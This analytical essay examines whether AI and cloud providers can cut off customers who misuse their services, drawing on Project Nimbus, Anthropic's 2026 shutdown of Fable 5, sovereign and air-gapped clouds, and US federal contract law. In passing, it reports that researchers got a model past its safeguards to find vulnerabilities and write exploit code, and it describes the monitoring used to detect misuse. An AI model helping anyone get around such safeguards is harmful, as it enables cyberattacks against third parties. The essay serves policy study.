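Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus in 2021. The contract is worth $1.2 billion and runs for an initial seven years, with a possible extension. Microsoft also bid, lost, and later dropped a court appeal against the result. Unit 8200 began storing the calls with Microsoft in 2022.

The Israeli government made itself heavily dependent on Google and Amazon. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* describes a 63-page procurement document listing bodies that must use Nimbus for any cloud services they need. They include the Bank of Israel, the airports authority and two state-owned arms makers, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries. Any office that wants another supplier has to ask two government committees for an exemption. A cutoff could therefore disrupt much of the state at once, so Israel had good reason to want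 a promise that service would continue, even if it never expected to break a usage policy.

Israel reportedly obtained a promise from Google and Amazon that goes much further than continuity through technical faults or a change of product. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract. The +972 account also appeared in Pearls and Irritations as *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’*. According to the documents, the contract forbids Google and Amazon from suspending services as Microsoft did, even if company policy changes or Israel's use violates their terms of service. A company that did so would face legal action for breach of contract and heavy financial penalties, though the amounts are not public.

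The reported clause removes a provider's usual power to suspend a customer for breaking its usage policy, including any rules the provider adds later. If Google banned mass interception of phone calls, for example, it could not enforce the ban by suspending Israel.

According to the documents, officials wanted this protection because they feared that a foreign court might order the companies to restrict service, or that the companies might do so themselves under pressure from employees or shareholders. Suppliers might, in the words of one document, "decide that a certain customer is causing them damage" and stop selling to it. Officials were particularly worried that activists would sue under European laws on companies' human-rights duties, although they thought such cases unlikely when they drafted the contract. In 2022 an Israeli Justice Ministry opinion named French and German laws that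 might lead to orders restricting services. Unit 8200 still kept its archive in Europe, with a supplier that had made no comparable promise.

Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept the conditions. If so, Israel treated the right to suspend as something suppliers could give up in exchange for business, and the suppliers had to decide whether to do so years before any particular misuse came to light.

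Israel also demanded that a company signal when a foreign court had ordered it to hand over Israeli data and forbidden it to tell Israel. The company was to send Israel a payment based on the dialling code of the court's country, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States. Israeli officials noted that their demands on US orders "might collide" with American law and force the companies to choose between the law and the contract. A company could face the same choice if a foreign court ordered it to stop the service.

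### Contract text and readings of it

The full contract is secret. Outsiders know about it from sources of varying strength, including an earlier investigation, The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (December 2024).

| Reported term | Source | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only the "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply to the cloud services | Overview on Israel's procurement website | Official text |
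| Israel may use any service in the suppliers' catalogue | The same overview | Official text |
| No "permitted use" rules for software in the government's digital marketplace | Separate marketplace document | Official text |
| Israel may move to the cloud, or create there, any content it wishes | Contract terms seen by the Guardian | Contract text, quoted in part |
| No suspension or restriction, even after a breach or a change of company policy | Leaked Finance Ministry documents | Journalists' paraphrase |
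| Any use allowed unless it breaks Israeli law, infringes copyright or resells the technology | Finance Ministry analysis | Officials' reading |
| The companies' own terms give way to the contract | Government memo from several months after signing | Officials' reading |
| "No restrictions" on the kind of data stored | Person familiar with the drafting | Anonymous account |

The ban on suspension is available only in paraphrase. It is therefore unclear whether the ban has exceptions, for example if an Israeli account were attacking the provider's own network, or whether blocking one request would count as a restriction. The Jerusalem Post and Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* relied on the Guardian's account, so they do not confirm the clause independently.

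Older evidence makes the clause more plausible. According to the procurement overview, Israel "adjusted" the winners' service agreements. Google's standard terms therefore do not govern the contract in their usual form, but the overview does not show what replaced them. In December 2020, before the award, Google's lawyer Edward du Boulay warned executives by email that they would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". He added that Israel could change the contract unilaterally and that Google would be almost unable to sue for damages over breaches of the permitted uses. The government was also open about its aim from the start. A May 2021 news report, cited in the encyclopedia article *Project Nimbus*, has the headline "Israel Government says AWS and Google can't boycott Nimbus Project".

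If the Finance Ministry's analysis is correct, the contract bars Google and Amazon from suspending Israel's access after a breach, and its broad permission to use any service means that few uses would count as a breach. Removing only the ban on suspension would therefore give the two companies less power than Microsoft had, because Microsoft's terms also forbade the mass surveillance of civilians.

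Google disputes this account. In 2024 it repeatedly said that the ministries using Nimbus "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy", and pointed journalists to the public versions of both. After the leak, it said that it had always been clear about the contract's terms, that nothing had changed, and that the new report was another attempt to falsely imply otherwise. It declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Google's later statement could be literally true if it meant the adjusted terms, but that reading does not fit its earlier references to the public versions.

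Amazon said that it respects its customers' privacy and has no "visibility into their workloads". Android Authority's *Google calls allegations of 'secret code' in international cloud services deal 'absurd'* (2025) reports that Google and Amazon both denied legal wrongdoing. That denial is mainly relevant to the coded payments, since agreeing not to suspend a customer is not obviously illegal. Israel's Finance Ministry called the suggestion that it makes companies break the law baseless. It said that "stringent contractual obligations", which it refused to disclose, bind both suppliers. In these replies, neither the companies nor the ministry said outright that Google or Amazon could suspend Israel for misuse.

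### The five conditions applied

Microsoft met the first condition, knowing about the misuse, only with outside help. Google and Amazon may be no better able to detect misuse. If Amazon cannot see its customers' work, as it says, it would probably have to wait for a journalist or whistleblower to report misuse, whatever its contract allowed.

The contracts differ most clearly on the right to suspend service. Microsoft could suspend the ministry, like any other customer, if it appeared to be breaking Microsoft's policy. Google and Amazon reportedly gave up that right before supplying anything.

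The three companies probably had similar technical means of suspending access. Microsoft could disable subscriptions because the data sat on its own machines. Google and Amazon built the main Nimbus data centres in Israel, so an Israeli court could more easily try to enforce the contract there. But nothing in the leaked terms suggests that either company lacks the technical ability to close an account.

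The companies' willingness to suspend services is harder to compare. Microsoft expected hundreds of millions of dollars from Unit 8200 over five years, a small amount next to its annual revenue of more than $280 billion. The company also faced protests and pressure from investors. An engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at its annual conference in May 2025, and protesters later occupied Smith's office. Sixty investors had demanded better oversight, although their combined stake of $80 million gave them little financial influence. By cutting off only some services, Microsoft could respond to its critics and keep most of its Israeli business.

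Google faced protests too, and dismissed 50 employees it said had taken part in them. In 2026 EFF complained that, more than a year and a half after it first wrote to Google and Amazon, neither had taken meaningful action on Nimbus. The reported penalties would make action more expensive, but the companies might not have acted even without them.

The two cases are connected on the last condition, whether withdrawal hinders the misuse. Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its archive to Amazon, which had reportedly promised not to suspend Israel. A non-termination clause with one company can weaken a cutoff by another, because the customer can move to a supplier that has agreed not to cut it off. The Nimbus contract also has two suppliers, so even if Google broke its promise and left, Israel could shift some of the work to Amazon.

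This does not establish that the clause is why Google and Amazon never acted. Neither has faced detailed public evidence, as Microsoft did, that a particular unit was using its servers for something its terms forbade. Israel also chose its suppliers partly for their willingness to accept the clause, and companies that agree to such a term may be less inclined to cut off a government anyway. Separating the clause's effect from the supplier's own inclination would require comparing how the same supplier responded to similar misuse under contracts with and without the clause.

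The Microsoft case is also an imperfect guide to AI models. Unit 8200 could copy its recordings and move them elsewhere, but a customer of a hosted model can't take the weights. Losing the model might therefore be more disruptive than losing storage, unless another supplier offers one that is good enough.

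## Can a developer switch off a model that runs on someone else's system?

A developer can usually switch off a model within hours if the developer or a cooperating cloud company runs the computers. It can't switch off a copy on a classified military network or one that a stranger has downloaded. Sovereign clouds fall between these cases. European governments want them partly because an American company would find them harder to turn off.

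### The developer's own service

Anthropic had to withdraw its most capable public model on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it in two versions: Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The directive barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. That evening Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

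Anthropic cut off all users, not only foreign ones, because the order took effect at once and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). An account may show who pays and where the requests come from, but it rarely shows the user's nationality. Checking nationality is even harder for business accounts, since one login can serve a company's whole staff or all the users of a public app.

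In this kind of shutdown, the developer's own servers refuse requests for one model but still answer requests for others. Claude Opus 4.8, a less powerful model, stayed available, so customers had a substitute the same night. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* repeats a Fortune source's claim that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported at 12:25 am that both models were off, so the shutdown took about seven hours at most.

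Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports a US official's confirmation that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, but it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. Anthropic had removed the model in an evening but needed more than two weeks to build a narrower remedy and satisfy the government.

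Some customers regained access to Mythos 5 earlier, on 26 June, when the government approved it for a set of US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. Anthropic could reopen the model to a list of named organisations far more easily than it could sort Fable's hundreds of millions of users by nationality. A developer that checks its customers' identities in advance has a better chance of cutting off only some of them.

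The shutdown proves that Anthropic had the technical means to withdraw a model. It is poor evidence that the company was willing to, because a government ordered it. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order, and Bove cites a Politico report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic also didn't have to accuse any customer of misuse. A developer that cuts off one large client on its own initiative can't blame the government for the decision and may have to defend it in court.

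### Copies on other companies' clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable 5 on their clouds. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service have their accounts with AWS, so Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke their access. In a status notice, copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), AWS told customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) dates the notice to 1:26 am UTC on 13 June, about four hours after Anthropic received the directive. Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* carried the same announcement.

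The request also reached companies that build Claude into their own products. GitHub (2026), Microsoft's platform for programmers, suspended Fable 5 throughout its Copilot coding assistant on 12 June. Google Cloud had evidently removed the model too, because it later told developers that Fable 5 would "be returning soon". Anthropic restored the model on its own platforms first and promised to re-enable it on the other clouds as quickly as possible. At least one, Amazon Bedrock, followed within hours, and a tester found the model working there on 1 July (Classmethod, *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

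These hosts had strong reasons to cooperate. They are American companies, the order was public, and ignoring it could have exposed them to penalties too. But if Anthropic asked AWS to cut off a single client for misuse, AWS would have to weigh the evidence and might lose the client's other business. Anthropic would also have to identify the client.

Anthropic's access to customer data on Bedrock changed twice in 2026. With earlier Claude models, customers' prompts stayed inside AWS. When Fable 5 launched, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and allow its staff to review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS now does the monitoring itself. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps all Fable traffic for up to 30 days,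 and its staff may review whatever an automated filter flags. AWS's *Data retention* says that the model's provider requires this review, but that AWS does not share the content with the provider. Anthropic can therefore require monitoring for misuse, but it depends on AWS to report what the monitoring finds.

On Copilot, by contrast, Anthropic itself retains prompts and answers for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, by default. GitHub (2026) offers some large customers an exemption until the end of the year. A developer can therefore see a model's traffic through one reseller but not another.

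Anthropic wants to replace these arrangements with a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Detecting misuse spread over many sessions and accounts requires stored logs, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, but many banks, hospitals and law firms can't easily let an outsider store their data. Under the new system, they can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated monitors search the logs for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen passwords, and send any warnings to the customer.

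This should help a bank catch a thief using an employee's login. It helps much less if the customer's management is behind the misuse. If Harrow, the imaginary debt collector, had been using the model to break into debtors' email accounts, the warning would have gone to Harrow. Anthropic runs the detection software and may keep some way to intervene, but it emphasises in its announcement that the customer's own people take over once the software flags something.

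### Microsoft and G42

A developer can keep control of a model hosted in another country. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. The companies also signed an assurance agreement, worked out with the US and UAE governments, that set rules on security and on who may use the technology.

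G42's subsidiary Khazna builds data centres in the Emirates, and Microsoft operates its own cloud in them. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using its chips in the country to run models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Microsoft runs the accounts and software, so it could presumably disable a model for an Emirati customer much as it disabled Unit 8200's subscriptions in the Netherlands.

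The location matters more if the host state stops cooperating. Emirati authorities could enter the building and seize the machines. They would not get a working cloud service without Microsoft's software and staff, but they might get the weights if Microsoft had stored them unprotected. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. Those penalties give G42 a reason to keep its promises, but they would not retrieve a stolen copy. The US government also has influence, though it works more slowly, because Microsoft needs US export licences to ship more advanced chips to the UAE.

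### Sovereign clouds run by the supplier

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. It has its own accounts, billing and network, and only EU residents operate it. Amazon says the cloud can run "indefinitely" if it loses its connection to the rest of the world, and that authorised staff in the EU have a replica of the source code needed to maintain it. Turner reports that AWS has also said the service could continue if the United States imposed restrictions.

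AWS can still deal with ordinary misuse. Its staff in Germany can suspend an account, probably as quickly as their colleagues elsewhere, but headquarters in Seattle can no longer act without them. InfoQ's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud amid Questions about U.S. Legal Jurisdiction* (2026) quotes an American AWS engineer who could see nothing inside the new cloud, not even in the service the engineer's own team develops.

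It is less clear whether the separation would hold if Amazon, the parent company, were determined to override it. Sebastian Vogelsang, a critic quoted in the same article, asked what would stop AWS or the US government from disabling the system remotely by revoking licences or updates. AWS had not answered. Amazon owns the whole operation, whereas two independent Chinese companies run AWS's regions in China. According to AWS's *Design approach*, global teams still develop the software that the European staff operate. The staff could probably keep the service running for some time without those teams, but maintaining it would be harder. The American engineer said some faults that would normally take a day or two to fix can already take a month.

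Fröhlich and Söldner's *AWS Sovereign Cloud* lists the AI models announced for this cloud as Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI, whose weights those companies have published. Amazon likewise promised Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models. Amazon both develops and hosts Nova 2 Lite, while Mistral and OpenAI gave up control of their models when they published the weights. A closed model such as Claude would raise a harder question, because Anthropic would have to leave a copy in a cloud designed to withstand orders from its home country.

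### Clouds run by a national partner

Some governments want a local company to own and operate the cloud as well. In France, Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's software, and Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's. In Germany, SAP's subsidiary Delos offers Microsoft's software to public bodies. S3NS obtained France's SecNumCloud certificate in December 2025. The certificate limits any single non-European shareholder to 24% of the company and all non-European shareholders together to 39%.

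In this arrangement only the partner can close a customer's account. Microsoft or Google can stop sending new software, but the existing software keeps working. The partner also inspects updates before installing them, which makes it hard for the supplier to hide an off switch in one. How long such a cloud could last without its supplier depends mainly on security. The service might run for months without trouble, or an attacker might in the first week find a serious flaw that the partner can't repair alone.

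An AI service involves one more company, the model's developer. In September 2025 SAP and OpenAI announced OpenAI for Germany, a service planned for 2026 that would run on Delos. If a German agency misused it, OpenAI would probably hear of it only through SAP, and would need SAP's help to cut off that agency without affecting the others. SAP might hesitate to offend the German state, which buys a great deal of other software from it.

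In October 2025, for a tender worth up to €180 million, the European Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework to measure how independent such services are. The Commission rates each bid on eight objectives, including the law that applies to the provider, control of data and AI, the ability to operate without foreign help, and the origin of hardware and software. Each objective gets a level from 0, where non-European parties have full control, to 4, where the EU does. At level 2, EU law applies and is enforceable but important foreign dependencies remain. At level 3, foreign parties have only marginal control. The Commission can exclude bids below a minimum level and rank the rest by a weighted score, in which the supply chain has the largest weight, at 20%.

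The Commission's work programme for 2026 also included a Cloud and AI Development Act, which could write criteria like these into law. A cloud scores higher on them if it is less dependent on foreign suppliers, regardless of why a supplier might cut off access. A cloud that scored 4 throughout would protect a ministry from an American sanctions order, but it would also leave an American developer unable to stop the ministry from using its model for a forbidden purpose. The European host could still stop that use if it had the evidence and was willing to confront its own government.

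### Isolated and classified systems

Google offers its Gemini models for isolated networks through Google Distributed Cloud, whose air-gapped version is designed to stay disconnected permanently. Microsoft (2026) announced in February that customers could run large AI models on fully disconnected installations of its equivalent product, Azure Local.

Microsoft used to require Azure Local to contact its cloud periodically, and the service lost functions if it stayed offline too long, according to TechRadar's *European users can now run a fully disconnected Azure Local service*. Microsoft could have used this requirement as a slow off switch by refusing the connection. It dropped the requirement for disconnected customers because defence agencies and regulated industries wanted to operate without it.

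Microsoft has more say before installation, because customers must first show what it calls a "validated business need". The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) could not tell whether Microsoft required this because of technical complexity or to discourage disconnected use, which makes billing harder. Gaynor (2026), in *Disconnected Operations for Azure Local*, found that the requirement still applied in July 2026. Customers that fall more than six months behind on updates lose Microsoft's support, including help with faults, but their models should keep working. Google and Microsoft could regain some control with expiring licences or encrypted weights, if customers accepted them.

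The most detailed public evidence about an isolated model concerns Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes for national-security agencies. The Pentagon has used it since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. During a dispute over Anthropic's usage restrictions, the Pentagon warned in a memorandum that the company could disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic sued over the sanctions that followed. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records facts that contradict the memorandum.

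The court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic hands the model over to the Pentagon or a main contractor and has no further part in the deployment. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

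Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks the model. Claude Gov's monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The court described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Axios' *Anthropic* reported that the company had already told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch".

This evidence came from Anthropic, which had an interest in appearing unable to interfere. But the government, which controls the systems and was best placed to contradict the evidence, offered no rebuttal and backed away from the claim about backdoor access.

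Anthropic's lack of access helped its case but made its rules harder to enforce. At the time of the dispute, its policy for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. If a unit had used Claude Gov for either and Anthropic had somehow found out, it could have complained, sued or refused to supply another model, but the existing one would have kept working. The company running the classified cloud might have been able to shut down the servers, but Anthropic would have had to persuade it to act against the Pentagon's wishes.

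The commercial version of Claude gave Anthropic more control, even over government users. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to make it usable for the agency. The refusals were unintended, but they show that a model's built-in limits can constrain a government agency without anyone closing its account.

The customer can always switch the model off. After President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove the products. It would probably not have agreed to let Anthropic stop Claude overnight, because it needed six months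 to replace it.

### Published weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights can end a user's licence but can't stop the user's copy from working. Ending the licence only withdraws legal permission. The software that runs the weights doesn't need to contact the developer, so the model will still run on any suitable hardware. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires users who break the terms to stop using the model and delete it. To enforce this, Meta has to discover the breach, identify the user and then either trust the user to comply or go to court.

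In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a chatbot called ChatBIT on an early Llama model. Meta's policy prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised. Meta had no account to close, and a lawsuit in China was unlikely to help.

Under some licences, a developer gives up even the legal right to object. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants irrevocable permission to use a model for any purpose. A customer that fears a cutoff may choose such a model even if a closed one performs better.

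Removing a model from download sites mostly hinders people who don't have a copy yet. When Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, the company sent takedown requests, but copies were already circulating on file-sharing networks. If a cloud company refuses to run a published model, a client with enough hardware of its own can still run it.

Published models also make withdrawing other models less effective. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report that led to the Fable shutdown, it found that Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration of an exploit. Kimi K2.7 comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company that published the weights of its earlier K2 models. If K2.7 can also be downloaded, an attacker in June 2026 could have used it to get this help, and no government order could have recalled it.

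### Withholding updates and new models

A developer that cannot switch off a model can still refuse to supply anything new. This takes effect slowly, because the customer's copy stays as capable as it was on delivery and only falls behind as newer models come out. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and by 1 September GitHub was offering Fable 5.1. A customer stuck with the older model would notice the difference sooner if its competitors or adversaries had the newer one.

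There is some evidence that governments care about access to a developer's next model. In early March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that shuts a supplier out of certain government systems on security grounds. By mid-April senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to collaborate on Mythos, Anthropic's next major model. The court order also cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. Access to the model therefore gave Anthropic some bargaining power even with a government that was punishing it. Making that government abandon a use it considered important would be much harder, particularly if another developer was ready to supply a comparable model.

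Withholding ordinary software updates is riskier. A hospital or ministry that stops receiving security fixes becomes easier to attack, which may harm patients and citizens who had no part in the misuse. A supplier can avoid this by continuing the fixes and withholding only new models. But that puts no pressure on a customer whose current model is already good enough for the misuse. Harrow, for example, could keep forging court letters for years with the model it already has.

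## What do US government and defense contracts say about a vendor stopping service?

A company that sells AI to a US government agency usually can't suspend the service on its own, even if it believes the agency has broken the contract. It has to file a claim and keep working while officials, and perhaps judges, consider the claim. These rules long predate the arguments about military AI. In 2026 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other federal agencies to use, also tried to stop developers from limiting what agencies do with a model. GSA later abandoned much of its effort.

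### The duty to keep performing

Most federal contracts contain a standard *Disputes* clause (2014). It requires a contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" until a dispute is finally resolved, and to comply with the contracting officer's decisions in the meantime. That officer manages the contract for the agency, so the agency makes the first decision on a complaint against it.

The basic version covers only disputes "arising under" the contract, meaning those that another term of the contract can resolve, such as a demand for more money after the agency changes its order. A developer might argue that serious misuse is a different kind of breach, so it may stop work. An alternative version also covers disputes "relating to" the contract. The federal rules on *Contract clauses* require officers to use this version when their agency has determined that work must continue during any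 such dispute. The Pentagon's own rules have long required it for aircraft, warships and missiles, and wherever the officer considers continued performance vital to national security. An officer could easily take that view of a model that helps plan operations.

GSA's terms for commercial products are more explicit. Under GSA's *Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023), a supplier "shall not unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend any rights granted to the Government". A supplier that believes an agency is in breach must pursue a legal claim "while continuing performance". These terms override the supplier's standard terms, including any usage policy they contain. The suspension clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's ordinary business terms would therefore be of little use against an agency that bought under GSA's terms.

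GSA wanted to bring ordinary software terms into line with federal law. According to a rulemaking notice on GovInfo, the government's document site, such terms may let a contractor terminate on just an allegation of breach, whereas the Contract Disputes Act sets out a process for resolving a breach. GSA rewrote its regulations in July 2026 and kept the ban almost word for word. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, required GSA's contracting officers to start using the new text by 19 October.

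The ban has an exception for suspensions "allowed by this contract". A developer can't rely on its own standard terms for this, but a suspension right negotiated into the schedule should count. The schedule is the part of the contract that describes what the agency is buying, and it takes precedence over every other part. A developer that wants the power to suspend service therefore has to bargain for it before signing. A developer with an unusually good model might succeed, but an integrator competing on price with ten others probably wouldn't ask.

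GSA's terms also make it hard for a supplier to forbid a use after the contract has begun. The supplier may revise its terms without the government's agreement only if the change is not material, and any change to the government's rights is material. AWS can bind a business to a new usage rule by posting it online, but a federal agency would be bound only if it signed a contract modification.

### From discovering misuse to getting a ruling

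Suppose a federal benefits agency buys a hosted model through GSA to answer letters. It later also uses the model to rank claimants by the political opinions in their social media posts, which the developer's usage policy forbids. An agency employee tells the developer.

The developer would begin by gathering evidence. If its agreement includes a right to audit the customer, GSA's terms preserve that right, at the developer's expense. These terms seem written for underpayment, since the only consequence they mention is an extra charge. The developer would then write to the contracting officer asking the agency to stop. Some disputes would end there, because senior officials may not have known about the ranking and may not want to defend it.

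If the agency refuses, the developer can submit a written claim asking the contracting officer to interpret the contract and find that the ranking falls outside it. The developer doesn't have to request money. If it requests more than $100,000, it must sign a certificate that the claim is made in good faith and that the supporting data are accurate. If an integrator holds the contract, the developer normally can't bring its own claim against the agency and must persuade the integrator to bring one.

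The officer has 60 days to decide a claim of $100,000 or less if the contractor makes a written request for a decision. For a larger certified claim, the officer has 60 days to either decide or name a date for the decision. Because these deadlines depend on the sum claimed, it is unclear how they apply to a developer that wants only an interpretation.

If the developer loses, it can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year. Either case could last more than a year. The developer has to keep the model running throughout, and the agency can keep using it to rank people.

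Even a win for the developer may not directly stop the misuse, because GSA's terms rule out an injunction against the government unless a statute explicitly provides for one. Damages would be small, because the agency has paid for every request and the misuse harms the claimants, not the developer. The most useful outcome for the developer would be a ruling that the contract forbids the ranking. The agency would probably obey it, and if it didn't, the developer would have a stronger case for refusing to continue.

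If a developer stops service without waiting, the agency can terminate the contract for cause, hire a replacement and claim the extra cost. If the remaining service was worth $2 million and a rival charges $2.6 million for it, the developer could owe $600,000. Under the regulations that Koses issued, officials are also to report serious performance failures to the officer who can debar a company from new federal contracts. Failures on more than one contract may warrant debarment, so cutting off three agencies for the same misuse would be riskier than cutting off one.

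GSA's schedule contracts, which are standing agreements that agencies order from, have long allowed either side to cancel on 30 days' notice. A developer that holds one can therefore stop new orders, but it generally still has to complete those already placed.

A model's built-in refusals can also block some of the uses that a suspension would stop. If the model already refused to profile people by their politics when the agency bought it, the developer hasn't suspended any service. A filter added in response to the agency's conduct would be harder to defend, because it would take away something the agency had been getting.

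### The government's right to leave

The government can end all or part of a standard commercial contract for its own convenience, without having to show a breach or any other reason. It pays for the work done and for reasonable costs caused by the termination, but not for the contractor's expected profit on the remaining work. AWS and Anthropic reserve a similar right to drop business customers on 30 days' notice, but in a federal contract normally only the government, as the customer, has that right.

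The government also has more control over how long the contract lasts. GSA's terms prohibit automatic renewal without an official's consent, and many federal contracts give the agency options to extend at an agreed price. The supplier cannot refuse these extensions.

This imbalance sensibly stops a contractor in a dispute over an invoice from switching off a payroll system to force the government to pay. But the rules treat a complaint about misuse in much the same way. A contractor that waits a year for its money can recover it with interest, while a claimant whom the agency wrongly ranks while a misuse dispute is pending has no comparable protection.

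### The Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum

A developer can claim that an agency broke a contract only if the contract forbids what the agency did. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to remove many such prohibitions. In a strategy memorandum issued that day, he called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

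An any-lawful-use clause does not forbid a supplier from suspending service, but it reduces the number of uses that would justify suspension. The Pentagon would not breach the contract by carrying out lawful surveillance that the developer's policy bans. Illegal surveillance would still be a breach, but the Pentagon's own lawyers would be the first to decide whether it was illegal, possibly in a classified opinion. The developer would have to challenge that opinion with little access to the facts.

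The memorandum could not by itself change contracts that suppliers had already signed. The Pentagon needed each supplier's agreement, and its attempt to get Anthropic to agree led to the dispute over the company's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Other parts of the memorandum affect how much pressure a developer can apply. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. A developer could therefore put pressure on the Pentagon by withholding its next model. But he also ordered modular designs, so that the Pentagon could replace one supplier's component without the main contractor's help. If that works, a developer's refusal would matter less, because the Pentagon could switch to a rival's model.

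Hegseth's memorandum instructs the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than using imperfectly aligned models, which don't always behave as intended. An official who follows that instruction is unlikely to interrupt a military project because a developer objects to how the department is using its model.

### GSA's AI clause in March, June and October

GSA went further than the Pentagon in a draft it released in March 2026 for civilian and other purchases. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract. It would have barred the system from refusing a request because of the developer's "discretionary policies". It would also have counted as part of the contract's schedule and so taken precedence over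 any conflicting terms from the developer or integrator.

The ban on refusals did not require developers to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer would presumably have had to remove a separate filter that blocked certain requests, such as those about surveillance, but could have kept a model whose training made it decline them. It would have been hard to tell which refusals came from a discretionary policy, since developers train models to follow their policies.

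The draft would also have made misuse harder to find. It allowed people at the developer or integrator to view government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents, and they would have had to record each inspection in a log the government could see. Checking whether an agency was following the usage policy might not have counted as necessary, and the agency could have learned of the investigation from the log.

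An agency and its supplier could still have agreed on different licence terms for a particular order. A developer with enough bargaining power might have used this to restore some of its restrictions. Integrators had reason to resist, because the draft made them responsible for the developer's compliance, so an integrator would have been in breach if the developer refused to allow a lawful use.

The licence would have been irrevocable but not perpetual. Under a two-year contract, the supplier could not have withdrawn it during the two years, but it would have ended with the contract. A perpetual licence has no end date, but the owner may be able to revoke it after a breach unless it is also irrevocable. The licence on OpenAI's gpt-oss models is both perpetual and irrevocable.

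A licence also only gives an agency permission to use a model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer's obligation to keep them running comes from the duty to continue performance. An irrevocable licence matters more when the agency has its own copy, because it would let the agency lawfully keep using that copy even after a dispute with the developer.

GSA published a gentler version on 17 June and invited comments until 3 August (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). GSA dropped both the any-lawful-purpose licence and the ban on policy-based refusals. According to Jenner & Block's client alert, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and only the commercially available features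 needed for that work. Under this version, the benefits agency that bought a model to answer letters would have had a weak claim to use it for political ranking.

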